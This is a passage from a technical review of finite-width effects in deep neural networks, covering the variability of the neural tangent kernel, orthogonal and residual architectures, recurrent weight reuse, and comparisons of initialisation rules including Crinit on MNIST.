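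## Does the kernel that governs training stay predictable at finite width?

At infinite width, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the same for every random network and stays fixed during training, so the theory can use it to predict which networks will train. At finite width, the kernel is predictable only when the network is much wider than it is deep. In ReLU networks at the critical point, the kernel varies between random networks by about 15% at width 1,000 and depth 10. At width 64 and depth 96, its standard deviation is about 13 times its mean.

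### What the kernel measures

A training step on one input also changes the output for other inputs, because all inputs share the same parameters. The NTK measures this side effect:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p) (∂f(x′)/∂θ_p),

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over all parameters θ_p. If the output for x′ is too large by r, a small step with learning rate η on the squared error changes f(x) by −ηΘ(x, x′)r.

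For a small example, take one input number x and N hidden neurons without an activation function or biases, so that f(x) = (1/√N) Σ_i v_i w_i x. The weights v_i and w_i start as standard Gaussian numbers. Differentiating gives

Θ(x, x′) = x x′ · (1/N) Σ_i (v_i² + w_i²).

With a single hidden neuron, Θ(1, 1) is 5 when v = 1 and w = 2 but 0.5 when v = w = 0.5, so the first network learns ten times as fast at the same learning rate. With N neurons, the average in the formula has mean 2 and a relative standard deviation of 1/√N, so at infinite width it is 2 in every network. Training also changes the kernel, because it changes the weights. To first order in η, a training step on x changes the average by −4ηrf(x)/N, which vanishes at infinite width.

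Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that both properties hold for deep nonlinear networks as the width goes to infinity at fixed depth. They wrote each weight as σ_w/√N times a trainable parameter with initial variance 1, which is equivalent to making the learning rate inversely proportional to the width.

With a fixed kernel, training is linear. The errors on the training inputs form a vector, and each step multiplies its component along an eigenvector of Θ by 1 − ημ, where η is the learning rate and μ is the eigenvalue. Combette and colleagues explain that training is stable only if η stays below 2/μ_max, so a component with eigenvalue μ needs on the order of μ_max/μ steps. The spread of the eigenvalues therefore determines the training time.

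### Trainability in each phase

At infinite width the kernel of a deep network is a sum over layers. Each layer contributes the covariance of the two inputs there, multiplied by the factors with which the later layers pass gradients back:

Θ(x, x′) ≈ Σ_ℓ q* C_ℓ Π_{m=ℓ}^{L} s(C_m),  with s(C) = σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(u′)].

Here s is the slope of the correlation map, which is χ₁ for an input paired with itself.

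In the ordered phase, only about the last 1/(1 − χ₁) layers contribute to the kernel. All inputs look alike by those layers, so all entries of the kernel approach the same number. A matrix of equal entries has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so the network learns little quickly besides a common shift of all its outputs. The difference between diagonal and off-diagonal entries shrinks with depth L roughly as Lχ₁^L. At χ₁ = 0.9, going from 50 to 100 layers therefore makes learning to distinguish the inputs about 100 times slower.

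In the chaotic phase, the kernel's diagonal entries grow as χ₁^L while the off-diagonal entries stay bounded. The network can fit each training example separately, but a gradient step on one example has relatively little effect on any other input, so the network doesn't generalise.

On the critical line, each diagonal entry of the kernel is q*L. For an off-diagonal entry, the slope factor is s ≈ 1 − 2κε, where ε is the decorrelation of the pair of inputs. At large depth, ε approaches 1/(κm) in layer m, so the factor becomes 1 − 2/m. Its product from layer ℓ to layer L is about (ℓ/L)², and the average of (ℓ/L)² over all layers is 1/3. Tamai and colleagues use this argument to explain why every off-diagonal entry tends to one third of the diagonal.

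The same argument gives one quarter for ReLU. The decorrelation between the signals falls as 9π²/(2m²), so the angle between them is 3π/m and the slope factor is 1 − 3/m.

With M training inputs and all off-diagonal entries at one third, the largest eigenvalue is (M + 2)/2 times the others at any depth. The network can still train, but each training example has the same effect on every new input, so its predictions hardly depend on the input. At the other extreme, if κL is very small, all entries are nearly equal and training is slow, as in the ordered phase.

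Between the extremes, inserting the compression law ε₀/(1 + κε₀ℓ) for a similar pair gives a ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal entries of

(3 + 3a + a²) / (3(1 + a)²),  with a = κε₀L.

The ratio is 0.91 at a = 0.1, 0.58 at a = 1 and 0.37 at a = 10. The kernel therefore separates similar from dissimilar pairs only if a is between about 0.1 and 10 for some of them. Tamai and colleagues give a corresponding range for κL, which they call rather loose. It runs from about 0.1/ε_max to 10/ε_min, up to a constant that depends on the inputs and the critical point, where ε_max and ε_min are the largest and smallest starting decorrelations in the training data. For decorrelations between 0.01 and 1, the range is 0.1 to 1,000, whereas Caesar's information measurements give an upper limit near 2.

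### The linear end of the critical line

The one-third limit requires a positive steady signal q*. At the linear end, where σ_b² = 0 and σ_w² = 1 for tanh, the signal fades with depth ℓ as 1/(Aℓ), with A = 2 for tanh and 1 for sine. The compression rate of tanh is about 2q² for a signal of size q, so it falls as 1/ℓ², and even infinitely many layers compress the inputs by only a finite amount.

Combette and colleagues proved that the kernel at this point becomes proportional to the correlation between the two inputs at the output:

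Θ(x, x′) → C_∞(x, x′)/(Aσ_w²).

The signal in layer ℓ has size 1/(Aℓ), and the squared gradient shrinks by a factor of about ℓ/L between the output and that layer. Their product is 1/(AL) for every layer, so the kernel is the correlation averaged over all layers, divided by A. For inputs of moderate size, C_∞ is close to the correlation of the inputs. Training is then fastest along the main directions in which the data vary, because the network is almost linear.

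Combette and colleagues checked the formula with 32 inputs and networks 256 neurons wide and 128 layers deep, whose weight matrices were random rotations. The kernel entries followed the predicted lines, with slope 1 for sine activations and ½ for tanh. With Gaussian weights, random fluctuations distorted the eigenvalues at width 256. In a network 1,024 wide and 1,024 deep, departures from the prediction became visible once the depth was close to the width. The Gaussian kernel was still less noisy than the correlation at the last layer of the same network, which they attribute to averaging over layers.

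### How much the kernel varies between networks

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, calculated the spread of the diagonal entry Θ(x, x) in ReLU networks with He's rule and biases that start at zero. They proved that

E[Θ²]/E[Θ]² ≈ e^(5L/N),

up to constant factors that do not depend on depth or width. A layer's contribution to the kernel is the squared signal that reaches it times the squared gradient that comes back to it. Together these contain about L random factors like those of a single signal, so the mean square grows in the same way, as (1 + 5/N)^L. If depth and width go to infinity together, the kernel stays random however many parameters the network has.

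Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, replaced the bounds with exact limits for ReLU networks in all three phases, also with biases starting at zero. In the chaotic phase, with t = L/N,

E[Θ²]/E[Θ]² → (e^(5t)/(2t)) · [1 − (1 − e^(−4t))/(4t)].

At the critical point, the formula is longer and depends on the input dimension. The table gives values from both formulas when the input dimension equals the layer width.

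| L/N | Example (width, depth) | Relative standard deviation, critical point | Relative standard deviation, chaotic phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000, 10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 1,000, 100 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 64, 32 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 64, 96 | 13 | 22 |

In the ordered phase, the relative standard deviation tends to zero. Seleznova and Kutyniok compared the limits with measurements from networks 100, 200 and 500 neurons wide, drawing 500 random networks for each setting. The measurements followed the formulas closely when the networks were sufficiently deep and wide.

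The phases differ because the kernel has a part from the weights and a part from the biases. Rescaling all the weights of a ReLU network multiplies the weight part by a common factor, so its relative spread stays the same. The weight part dominates in the chaotic phase but vanishes with depth in the ordered phase, leaving a kernel that comes from the bias gradients in the last few layers. Those layers are too few for much randomness to accumulate.

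This remainder carries almost no information about the inputs. Seleznova and Kutyniok measured the ratio of the kernel's off-diagonal to diagonal entries for five starting correlations between 0.1 and 0.9, and in the ordered phase it rose quickly towards 1 with depth. The ordered phase is therefore where a deep network's kernel is most predictable but least useful for training. The border of this phase is also gradual at finite width. A network of width N behaves much like a critical one once 1 − σ_w²/2 is comparable with 1/N, which at width 200 means σ_w² of about 1.99.

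Infinite-width theory gives one largest stable learning rate for every random draw of a network, but at L/N = 0.1 the kernel varies so much between draws that the same rate can be too large for one and needlessly small for another. The kernel's distribution is also skewed, with its typical value below the mean, so a typical network starts to learn more slowly than the theory predicts.

### Corrections to the average kernel

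Recent calculations suggest that the mean kernel is much more predictable. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) applies to the kernel the kind of diagram expansion that Grosvenor and Jefferson used for signals. It derives a layer-by-layer recursion for the first correction to the mean kernel and solves it numerically for GeLU networks. In the fourth layer, the corrected off-diagonal entry matched the average over 100,000 random networks at widths above about 20, where the infinite-width value still differed visibly from that average.

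For ReLU and other scale-free activation functions, the mean diagonal entry provably has no finite-width correction, while the off-diagonal entries have one that disappears only as the width grows. The diagonal entry of a ReLU network can still vary by a factor of ten or more between networks, even though its average exactly equals the infinite-width value.

Guillen and colleagues also proved that the infinite-width critical settings keep all averages involving the kernel critical, at every order in 1/N. They tested this in ReLU networks of width 200 with up to 30 layers, averaging over 1,000 networks. The mean kernel grew linearly with depth at σ_w² = 2, grew exponentially above that value, and decayed exponentially below it.

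This result is compatible with the exponential e^(5L/N) of Hanin and Nica, because each term in the expansion of that exponential, 1 + 5L/N + (5L/N)²/2 + …, grows only as a power of the depth, as criticality at each order requires. Only the sum of all the terms grows exponentially. As with the distance between two inputs, the result concerns averages over networks and does not rule out a different critical point for the typical network.

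### Why the kernel moves during training

The kernel is built from the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, and these derivatives change during training unless the output is linear in the parameters. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, describes this with an endless chain of equations, in which the kernel sets how fast the errors change the output, a third-order kernel sets how fast they change the kernel, and so on. Calculations at finite width keep only the terms that matter at order 1/N.

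A kernel that changes during training can adapt to the task, whereas a fixed kernel's value for two images does not depend on whether they have the same label. This adaptation is one meaning of feature learning, in which a network develops internal representations suited to the data. Finite width therefore makes the kernel less predictable but also allows it to improve.

Hanin and Nica calculated how far the first step of training moves the kernel, for squared error and a single training input. Relative to the kernel's mean, the average change per unit of learning rate is, up to constant factors,

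(L²/(N n₀)) e^(5L/N),

where n₀ is the number of input values. For images of 784 pixels, this expression is about 0.0001 for 10 layers of 1,000 neurons and about 330 for 96 layers of 64 neurons. They conjecture that networks with a small but nonzero L/N are stable enough to train and still flexible enough to learn features.

Seleznova and Kutyniok extended the calculation to the other phases. As depth and width grow together, the relative change in the kernel in the first training step tends to zero in the ordered phase and to infinity in the chaotic phase. Their experiments show that the first step is a limited guide to the rest of training. They trained ReLU networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons on MNIST using Adam, with σ_w² of 1.0, 2.0 and 2.2, and tracked the kernel on 100 images for up to 3,000 epochs. The kernel changed noticeably even in the ordered phase, although L/N was only 0.07.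 Its entries for images of the same digit grew relative to those for different digits, fastest early in training.

### Does training amplify the randomness?

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, followed the kernel's randomness through training. They scaled the output so that features change even at infinite width, with an adjustable strength. If that strength is close to zero, each network keeps its own random kernel throughout. For a single training example with target y and an output that starts at zero, the remaining error after time t is ye^(−Kt), where K is the kernel. A small random deviation in K therefore gives the error a variance of

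y² t² e^(−2Kt) Var(K),

which rises until t = 1/K and then fades as the network fits the example.

One test of the theory used 1,000 tanh networks, with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, trained on a single example. The squared deviations from the infinite-width predictions fell as 1/N, where N is the network width. The variance of the training error rose and then fell to zero, but the output for a test input still varied across the networks at the end of training. Stronger feature learning lowered this remaining variance. It first raised the kernel's variance and then reduced it below its starting value.

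In linear networks of depth 4, variance accumulated from layer to layer, in the activations on the forward pass and in the gradients on the backward pass. Feature learning reduced the kernel's final variance relative to its squared mean, but it also produced higher peaks in the variance of the training error.

Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained convolutional ReLU networks of depth 6 on CIFAR-10, eight for each width N. Narrower networks learned more slowly, even after averaging the outputs of all eight. The fitted training rate changed in proportion to 1/N in wide networks, but not in those with fewer than about 100 channels per layer. They attribute the slowdown to a lower average kernel during training. Random variation in the kernel K would also contribute, since the average of e^(−Kt) over random values of K is larger than e^(−Kt) at the average K.

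### What fails first as L/N grows

The first prediction to fail at finite width is that all networks share one kernel, and any training speed or learning rate calculated from that kernel fails with it. For ReLU, the kernel's relative standard deviation at the critical point is about 1.5√(L/N) when L/N is small, so keeping it to 10% requires a network more than 200 times as wide as it is deep.

The number of training examples also limits how predictable the kernel is at finite width. According to *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025), once the width is comparable with the number of examples, each layer's matrix of similarities between training inputs behaves like a random matrix, and its eigenvalues differ significantly from those at infinite width. MNIST has 60,000 training images, far more than the width of any network discussed here,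 so predictions about the slowest directions of training are doubtful even in shallow networks.

In most cases, the next assumption to fail is that the kernel stays constant during training. The point at which it fails depends on more than L/N. The kernel's change in the first training step contains the factor L²/(N n₀), so at the same L/N, the kernel changes more in a deeper network or one with fewer inputs. Small changes also add up over many steps, as in the 20-layer MNIST networks.

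On the critical line, the one-third limit lasts longer, until the depth is comparable with the width. The limit relies on the decorrelation between two inputs falling as 1/(κℓ). At finite width the decorrelation eventually falls exponentially, so the two inputs become nearly identical and their kernel entries nearly equal. Using the finite-width law of Tamai and colleagues in the kernel sum, but keeping the infinite-width slope factors, gives a rough estimate for their tanh networks. In this estimate, the off-diagonal entries rise from 0.33 of the diagonal in very wide networks to 0.42 when the depth is 1.5 times the width, and 0.59 when it is 4.5 times the width. The infinite-width kernel of a very deep critical network resembles that of a chaotic network, which trains but generalises poorly. The kernel of a narrow network of the same depth instead moves towards that of the ordered phase,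 where training is slow.

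## Which architectures and weight distributions weaken finite-width effects?

Replacing Gaussian weight matrices with random rotations removes most finite-width noise from nearly linear tanh networks, but only about two fifths of the drift from ReLU networks. Scaling down residual blocks and using activation functions closer to linear also reduce finite-width effects. Reusing one weight matrix at every step, as a recurrent network does, increases the noise, and mean-field theory for a network of width N then fails after about √N steps instead of about N layers.

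### Orthogonal weights

When a Gaussian weight matrix multiplies a fixed vector of activations, the squared length of the result varies between random draws with a relative variance of 2/N. Orthogonal weights, which are σ_w times a random rotation or reflection, remove this variation because they stretch every vector by exactly σ_w and leave the angles between vectors unchanged. The previous layer's activations then exactly determine the signal size, the squared distance between two inputs and the overlap between signal and difference, so these quantities vary between networks only because of the activation function.

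A linear network with orthogonal weights and σ_w² = 1 preserves every length and distance at any width and depth. Orthogonal weights do not move the mean-field edge of chaos, because the matrix entries still have variance σ_w²/N.

Caesar adapted the drift formula to orthogonal weights. With Gaussian weights, an average of some function f over the neurons of a layer has variance Var(f)/N. With orthogonal weights, any part of f that is a combination of z², zδ and δ² cannot fluctuate, where z is a pre-activation and δ the difference between the two inputs there. The relative variance 3P₄/P² − 1 in the drift becomes

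3P₄/P² − 3 − 2(q\*P′/P)².

For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05 this lowers it from 3.03 to about 0.8, and the whole coefficient a₁ falls from −1.68 to −0.51. The improvement depends strongly on the steady signal:

| Steady signal q\* | a₁, Gaussian weights | a₁, orthogonal weights | N × drift measured at width 200, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1.02 | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| 0.05 | −1.06 | −0.021 | −0.020 |
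| 0.15 | −1.21 | −0.109 | −0.091 |
| 0.4 | −1.51 | −0.354 | −0.292 |
| 1 | −2.05 | −0.859 | −0.750 |

At q\* = 0.15, a tanh network 64 wide and 96 deep typically preserves about 87% of a small squared distance between two inputs with orthogonal weights, compared with 16% with Gaussian weights. At q\* = 1, orthogonal weights reduce the drift by less than a factor of three, because much of the noise then comes from the activation function.

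With orthogonal weights, the measured drift is 13 to 18% smaller in magnitude than the theory predicts for q\* of 0.15 and above. The theory assumes that each pre-activation is exactly Gaussian, which is only approximately true with orthogonal weights, but Caesar did not calculate whether this explains the gap. The measured shift of the critical weight variance is about four times smaller than with Gaussian weights. The formulas alone predict a factor of 3.3, and the same unexplained gap accounts for the rest.

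Day, Kahn and Roberts (2023), in *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights*, calculated the covariance between the squared pre-activations of two neurons in the same layer, for a single input at the critical settings without biases. The table gives this covariance after many layers ℓ, in units of q²/N, where q is the signal size. The Gaussian values are those of Hanin's recursion.

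| Activation | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2ℓ | −2 |
| Tanh | 2ℓ/3 | −2 |
| ReLU | 5ℓ | 3ℓ |

The value −2 means the signal size does not fluctuate at this order. If the total squared length is fixed, a large pre-activation at one neuron leaves less for the others, so the covariance is slightly negative. Measurements on 1,000 random networks of width 100 with 10 hidden layers agreed well with these predictions at small depth but departed from them in deeper layers, most of all for ReLU. Day and colleagues also simulated the leading fluctuations of the neural tangent kernel at initialisation. With orthogonal weights, these levelled off at a depth of about 20 instead of growing without limit.

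Combette and colleagues extended the argument to pairs of inputs. They estimated that, in a network of width N, the relative error of the mean-field correlation is of order 1/√N at any depth with orthogonal weights and of order √(ℓ/N) at layer ℓ with Gaussian weights. They based this on a calculation for a single input and assumed that pairs behave the same way. Simulations of sine networks 512 neurons wide supported the estimate. Correlations drifted randomly from layer to layer with Gaussian weights but stayed close to the mean-field curve with orthogonal weights.

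These two results apply at the linear end of the critical line, where the signal fades with depth and a tanh or sine network becomes increasingly linear. Further along the line, q\* stays positive, every layer remains equally nonlinear, and noise keeps accumulating even with orthogonal weights. In Caesar's simulations at q\* = 0.4, the variance of the log squared distance was 0.86/N per layer with orthogonal weights, compared with about 3.7/N with Gaussian weights.

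### Why rotations help ReLU less

In a scale-free network, one can separate the two sources of noise exactly. A Gaussian matrix acts on a given vector like a random rotation followed by a random change of length, and that change of length is the one in a linear Gaussian network. The Lyapunov exponent with orthogonal weights is therefore the Gaussian exponent minus that of a linear Gaussian network of the same width, as in the formula that Kogler and colleagues proved. For large N, the log squared norm drifts by

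−(C_α − 2)/(2N)

per layer, instead of −C_α/(2N). For ReLU, C is 5, so the drift falls from −2.5/N to −1.5/N.

At width 64 with slope 0.1, the exponent is −0.012 for orthogonal weights and −0.020 for Gaussian ones. After 100 layers, the typical norm falls to 0.30 of its starting value with orthogonal weights and 0.14 with Gaussian ones. At width 8 the exponents are −0.123 and −0.188, so even orthogonal weights with the standard scaling lose almost all of the signal over 100 layers. Kogler and colleagues give the scaling that sets the exponent to zero, which raises σ_w² from 1.98 to 2.53 at width 8 and to 2.03 at width 64.

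Orthogonal weights do not make silent ReLU layers less likely. A random rotation points the activation vector in a uniformly random direction, so all N pre-activations are negative with probability 2^(−N), the same as with Gaussian weights.

Drawing the weights independently from a non-Gaussian distribution also changes little. In a linear network, the relative variance of one layer's squared norm is 2/N plus a term of order 1/N² that depends on the distribution, so uniform weights produce the same drift to leading order. In a nonlinear network, non-Gaussian weights add a term to a₁, but Caesar did not evaluate that term for tanh.

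### Unequal layer widths

When layers differ in width, layer ℓ adds a variance of C/N_ℓ to the log squared norm, where N_ℓ is its width, so the sum of reciprocal widths, Σ 1/N_ℓ, replaces L/N. Hanin and Rolnick (2018) proved in *How to Start Training* that keeping this sum bounded in fully connected ReLU networks prevents the variance of the signal's length from growing exponentially with depth.

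The narrowest layers dominate the sum. A layer of 8 neurons contributes 1/8, as much as 64 layers of 512 neurons. Adding it to a ReLU network with 64 layers of 512 doubles the sum to 0.25 and, under He's rule, lowers the typical squared signal from 73% of its starting value to about 54%. These figures are slightly optimistic because the 1/N formula underestimates the loss in very narrow layers. Kogler and colleagues' exact exponent for slope 0.1 implies that the layer of 8 reduces the typical signal as much as nearly 80 layers of 512.

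For a fixed depth and total number of neurons, the sum of reciprocal layer widths is smallest when all layers have the same width. A network whose layers alternate between 32 and 96 neurons has an average width of 64 but is as noisy as an equally deep network of constant width 48.

Orthogonal weights do little to reduce finite-width effects at a bottleneck. A matrix from 512 neurons to 8 discards most directions of its input, and the fraction of the squared length that survives depends on the random choice of directions. With orthogonal weights, the relative variance of that fraction is 0.245, compared with 0.25 for a Gaussian matrix.

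### Activation functions adjusted to depth

In a leaky ReLU network, a larger slope α reduces noise as well as compression. The mean-field correlation map at the critical point is

C_{ℓ+1} = C_ℓ + (s/π)(√(1 − C_ℓ²) − C_ℓ arccos C_ℓ),  with s = (1 − α)²/(1 + α²).

For ReLU s is 1, and for a linear network it is 0. Caesar chooses α so that the compression over the whole depth is one nat, the same limit as for tanh. Solving the map for decorrelations between 0.001 and 1 gives s ≈ 4.4/L:

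| Depth L | Slope α | Noise coefficient C_α | Drift of the log squared norm under He's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| any (ReLU) | 0 | 5 | −2.5/N |
| 32 | 0.57 | 2.8 | −1.4/N |
| 96 | 0.73 | 2.3 | −1.1/N |

The weight variance 2e^(C_α/(2N))/(1 + α²) then cancels the remaining drift. It cannot cancel the random loss of angle between inputs, but the larger slope reduces that too. In a nearly linear network of width N, the noise in each layer changes the correlation C between two inputs by −C(1 − C²)/(2N) on average, with a variance of (1 − C²)²/N. For two similar inputs at an angle θ, the average change and the variance together lower the typical ln sin²θ by 1/N per layer, half the loss of 2/N in a ReLU network.

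Adding these two noise terms to the mean-field map produces a random walk that has a limit when depth and width grow together. *The Neural Covariance SDE* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2022) describes that limit with a stochastic differential equation. The compression and the noise stay comparable only if 1 − α shrinks as 1/√N. Caesar's rule has the same form, since s ≈ 4.4/L makes 1 − α fall as roughly 3/√L at large depth.

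Scale-free activations such as leaky ReLU have an advantage over tanh in deep, narrow networks. On the finite-width edge of chaos, a tanh network 32 wide and 96 deep compresses its inputs by at least 1.9 nats, because less compression would require a negative bias variance, which is impossible. A leaky ReLU network does not need to maintain a steady signal, so adjusting its negative slope can reduce the compression at any width.

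### Residual connections

Each block of a residual network computes

z_{ℓ+1} = z_ℓ + β W_ℓ φ(z_ℓ),

where W_ℓ is a fresh random matrix and β scales the block. A small squared distance then grows by a factor of 1 + β²σ_w²P per layer, which is never below 1. Residual networks of this form have no ordered phase in which the difference between two inputs dies out.

With β = 1, the growth depends on the activation function. For ReLU with σ_w² = 2, the squared signal doubles at every layer, so after 96 layers it is about 10²⁹ times its starting size. For tanh, each block adds a bounded amount, so the squared signal grows only linearly with depth. More and more neurons saturate, P falls as 1/√ℓ, and the logarithm of the squared distance grows as √L instead of L. Yang and Schoenholz (2017) found this slower-than-exponential growth in *Mean Field Residual Networks*.

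Finite-width noise needs a separate calculation. Take linear blocks with σ_w² = 1, so that the added vector is Gaussian and has β² times the signal's mean square. The new squared norm varies mainly through the overlap between the old signal and the added vector, and its relative variance is

(4β² + 2β⁴) / (N(1 + β²)²).

With β = 1, each layer adds a variance of 1.5/N to the log squared norm, not much less than the 2/N of a network without residual connections, so the total variance is still proportional to L/N. Li, Nica and Roy (2021) found the corresponding result for ReLU in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, where the output follows a log-Gaussian law that depends on the ratio of depth to width as both grow together.

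Scaling each block by β = 1/√L changes this. The mean squared signal then grows by (1 + 1/L)^L, which is at most e. Each layer adds a variance of only about 4/(LN), so the total is about 4/N whatever the depth. For linear blocks in a network 64 wide and 96 deep, the variance of the log squared norm is:

| Network | Formula | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| No residual connections | 2L/N | 3.0 |
| Residual, β = 1 | 1.5L/N | 2.25 |
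| Residual, β = 1/√L | about 4/N | 0.06 |

The scaling also makes it much less important to set the weight variance exactly at the critical point. In a plain ReLU network of 96 layers, doubling σ_w² multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by 2⁹⁶. With scaled residual blocks, it multiplies the squared distance by about e.

### Normalisation

Many networks normalise the signal inside each layer, in the simplest form by setting the mean squared pre-activation of every input to a fixed q. Without biases, the weight variance then cancels out, because it scales the signal and the difference between two inputs equally. Relative to the signal, a small squared distance perpendicular to it is multiplied by qP(q)/V(q) at each layer.

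For ReLU this factor is exactly 1 at any σ_w². For tanh it is above 1 at every q (1.10 at q = 0.57), so a plain tanh network of this kind is always chaotic. The activation function and q therefore determine the phase, and there is no critical σ_w² for finite width to shift.

Normalisation removes the random drift in the signal's length but not in the angle θ between inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, normalisation leaves these angles unchanged, so ln sin²θ for a typical pair of inputs still falls by 2/N per layer.

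*Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (Labatie, 2019) studied ReLU networks of bounded width with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron using its mean and variance over a batch of inputs. In deep networks without residual connections, either the signal collapsed towards a point or a line, or the sensitivity to input noise grew exponentially with depth. This happened with or without batch normalisation. In networks with both batch normalisation and residual connections, the sensitivity grew as a power of the depth.

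A simple estimate explains the power law. Each normalised block adds an output of about the same size, so the squared signal after ℓ blocks is proportional to ℓ, and the next block changes it by a fraction 1/ℓ. The product of factors 1 + c/ℓ over all blocks scales as a power of the depth. For linear blocks, the same argument gives a finite-width variance of about 4 ln(L)/N. The exact sum is 0.24 in the example above.

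Labatie set the weight variance by He's rule, so the analysis does not find a critical value for it. Caesar's formula for the shift does not cover residual or normalised networks. Neither result therefore gives a finite-width critical point for transformers, which combine normalisation and residual connections with attention.

### Weights reused at every step

A recurrent network processes a sequence by applying the same weight matrix at each step, so the number of steps t corresponds to depth. At infinite width, the signal size is the same as if each step had its own independent matrix, but at finite width the repeated matrix keeps amplifying the same directions.

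Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, derived the mean squared norm exactly for linear recurrences with complex Gaussian weights of variance 1/N. Starting from an input of mean square 1, it is

(N / ((t+1)(t+2))) · [ Π_j (1 + j/N) − Π_j (1 − j/N) ],

where each product runs from j = 0 to t + 1. In a feedforward network with new weights at each layer, the mean stays exactly 1. The proof counts the ways in which the weights of the 2t matrix factors can pair up. With fresh weights only one pairing contributes. Reuse allows many more, and the first correction is about t⁴/(24N²), which becomes noticeable when t is comparable with √N. At width 1,024, where √N is 32, the formula gives:

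| Steps t | t/√N | Mean squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 64 | 2 | 1.83 |
| 96 | 3 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 4 | 159 |

Gradients follow the same law. The mean for real Gaussian weights is at least as large, and in Seleznova's simulations it was larger. As with the distance between two inputs, the average over networks may not describe a typical network.

Bar, Seleznova and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences*, give an explanation that applies to individual matrices. After many steps, the signal grows or shrinks according to the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. For σ_w² = 1, the spectral radius is 1 at infinite width but tends to be slightly larger at finite width, and applying the matrix repeatedly amplifies the excess. They propose a width-dependent rescaling that puts the spectral radius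 slightly below 1. This makes the weights smaller, whereas a typical feedforward network needs larger ones. Grosvenor and Jefferson's results for a model that also reuses its weights suggested a shift in the same direction.

Seleznova also found the effect in simulated recurrent networks with ReLU and with a leaky ReLU of slope 0.5, each at its mean-preserving weight variance. Their mean squared signal grew faster than in the linear case, while the mean squared signal of feedforward networks with the same activation functions and new weights drawn at every layer stayed close to 1.

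## Do narrow networks train best where the theory says?

A network 10 neurons wide and 100 layers deep trains only if its weight variance is corrected for finite width. In 32-layer networks 32 or 64 neurons wide, the same correction speeds up training by 4 to 11% but changes the final accuracy by less than the measurement error. The steady signal q* and the weights of the first layer matter much more than the correction in these networks.

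Most of the evidence comes from Caesar and from Kogler and colleagues, who each compared a corrected rule with the standard ones. Hanin and Rolnick ran an early test on ReLU networks, and Ghavasieh and colleagues scanned very deep tanh networks. Lee, Choi and Kim (2024) tried weight matrices close to the identity matrix in *Robust Weight Initialization for Tanh Neural Networks with Fixed Point Analysis*. None of the networks in the table has normalisation layers or residual connections.

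| Test | Width | Depth | Activation | Data | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | 64 | 32, 96 | tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU | MNIST | 100 per rule | Correction leaves accuracy unchanged |
| Caesar | 32 | 32, 96 | tanh, leaky ReLU | MNIST | 100 per rule | Same; no tanh rule trains well at 96 layers |
| Caesar | 64 | 32, 96 | tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU | Fashion-MNIST | 50 to 100 for most rules | Best tuned σ_w² without biases is 1.19 to 1.41 for tanh |
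| Kogler and colleagues | 10 | 100 | leaky ReLU | MNIST | 100 per rule | Corrected rules train far more often |
| Kogler and colleagues | 2 | 60 | leaky ReLU | a polynomial | 100 per rule | He's rule learns only a constant |
| Hanin and Rolnick | 10 to 30 | varied | ReLU | MNIST | 100 per point | Sum of reciprocal widths predicts how soon learning starts |
| Lee and colleagues | 2 to 512 | 20 | tanh | four image sets | 10 per rule | Near-identity weights help most at widths 2 and 8 |
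| Ghavasieh and colleagues | 200 to 600 | 300 | tanh | MNIST | not stated | Training starts at σ_w² closer to 1 in wider networks |

### The Crinit rule

Caesar's rule, Crinit (from "critical initialisation"), computes the variances from the activation function, the depth L and the width N, without a search. For a tanh network, it first takes the largest steady signal q* at which the network compresses the similarities of its inputs by at most one nat over its whole depth. It then sets

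σ_w² = e^(−a₁/N) / P(q*),  σ_b² = q* − σ_w² V(q*).

The factor e^(−a₁/N) cancels the drift. Without it, these formulas give the mean-field edge of chaos. The second formula lowers the bias variance to keep q* at its target.

In networks that are deep for their width, the second formula gives a negative bias variance. Crinit then uses the point on the finite-width edge of chaos without biases, which is σ_w² = 1.31 at width 64. At that width, this happens with 96 layers but not with 32.

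The rule also includes Caesar's smaller first-layer weights, which start the signal at its steady size. For leaky ReLU networks, Crinit instead sets the slope α according to the depth and uses the corrected σ_w² for that slope, without biases.

### Width 64 on MNIST

Caesar trained tanh networks for two epochs (936 steps) using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. For each rule, Caesar used pilot runs to choose one of three learning rates, then trained a hundred new networks at that rate. The table shows their mean test accuracy and, for the 32-layer networks, the mean number of steps to reach 85% training accuracy.

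| Rule | σ_w², σ_b² at 96 layers | Accuracy, 32 layers | Steps, 32 layers | Accuracy, 96 layers | Networks that reached 85%, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 0.33, 0 | 0.114 | none reached it | 0.114 | 0 |
| LeCun | 1, 0 | 0.944 | 257 | 0.713 | 10 |
| He | 2, 0 | 0.939 | 234 | 0.567 | 0 |
| Typical norm preserved | 1.016, 0 | 0.945 | 247 | 0.744 | 18 |
| Mean-field edge of chaos | 1.244, 0.002 | 0.951 | 164 | 0.893 | 88 |
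| Crinit | 1.311, 0 | 0.952 | 159 | 0.903 | 91 |

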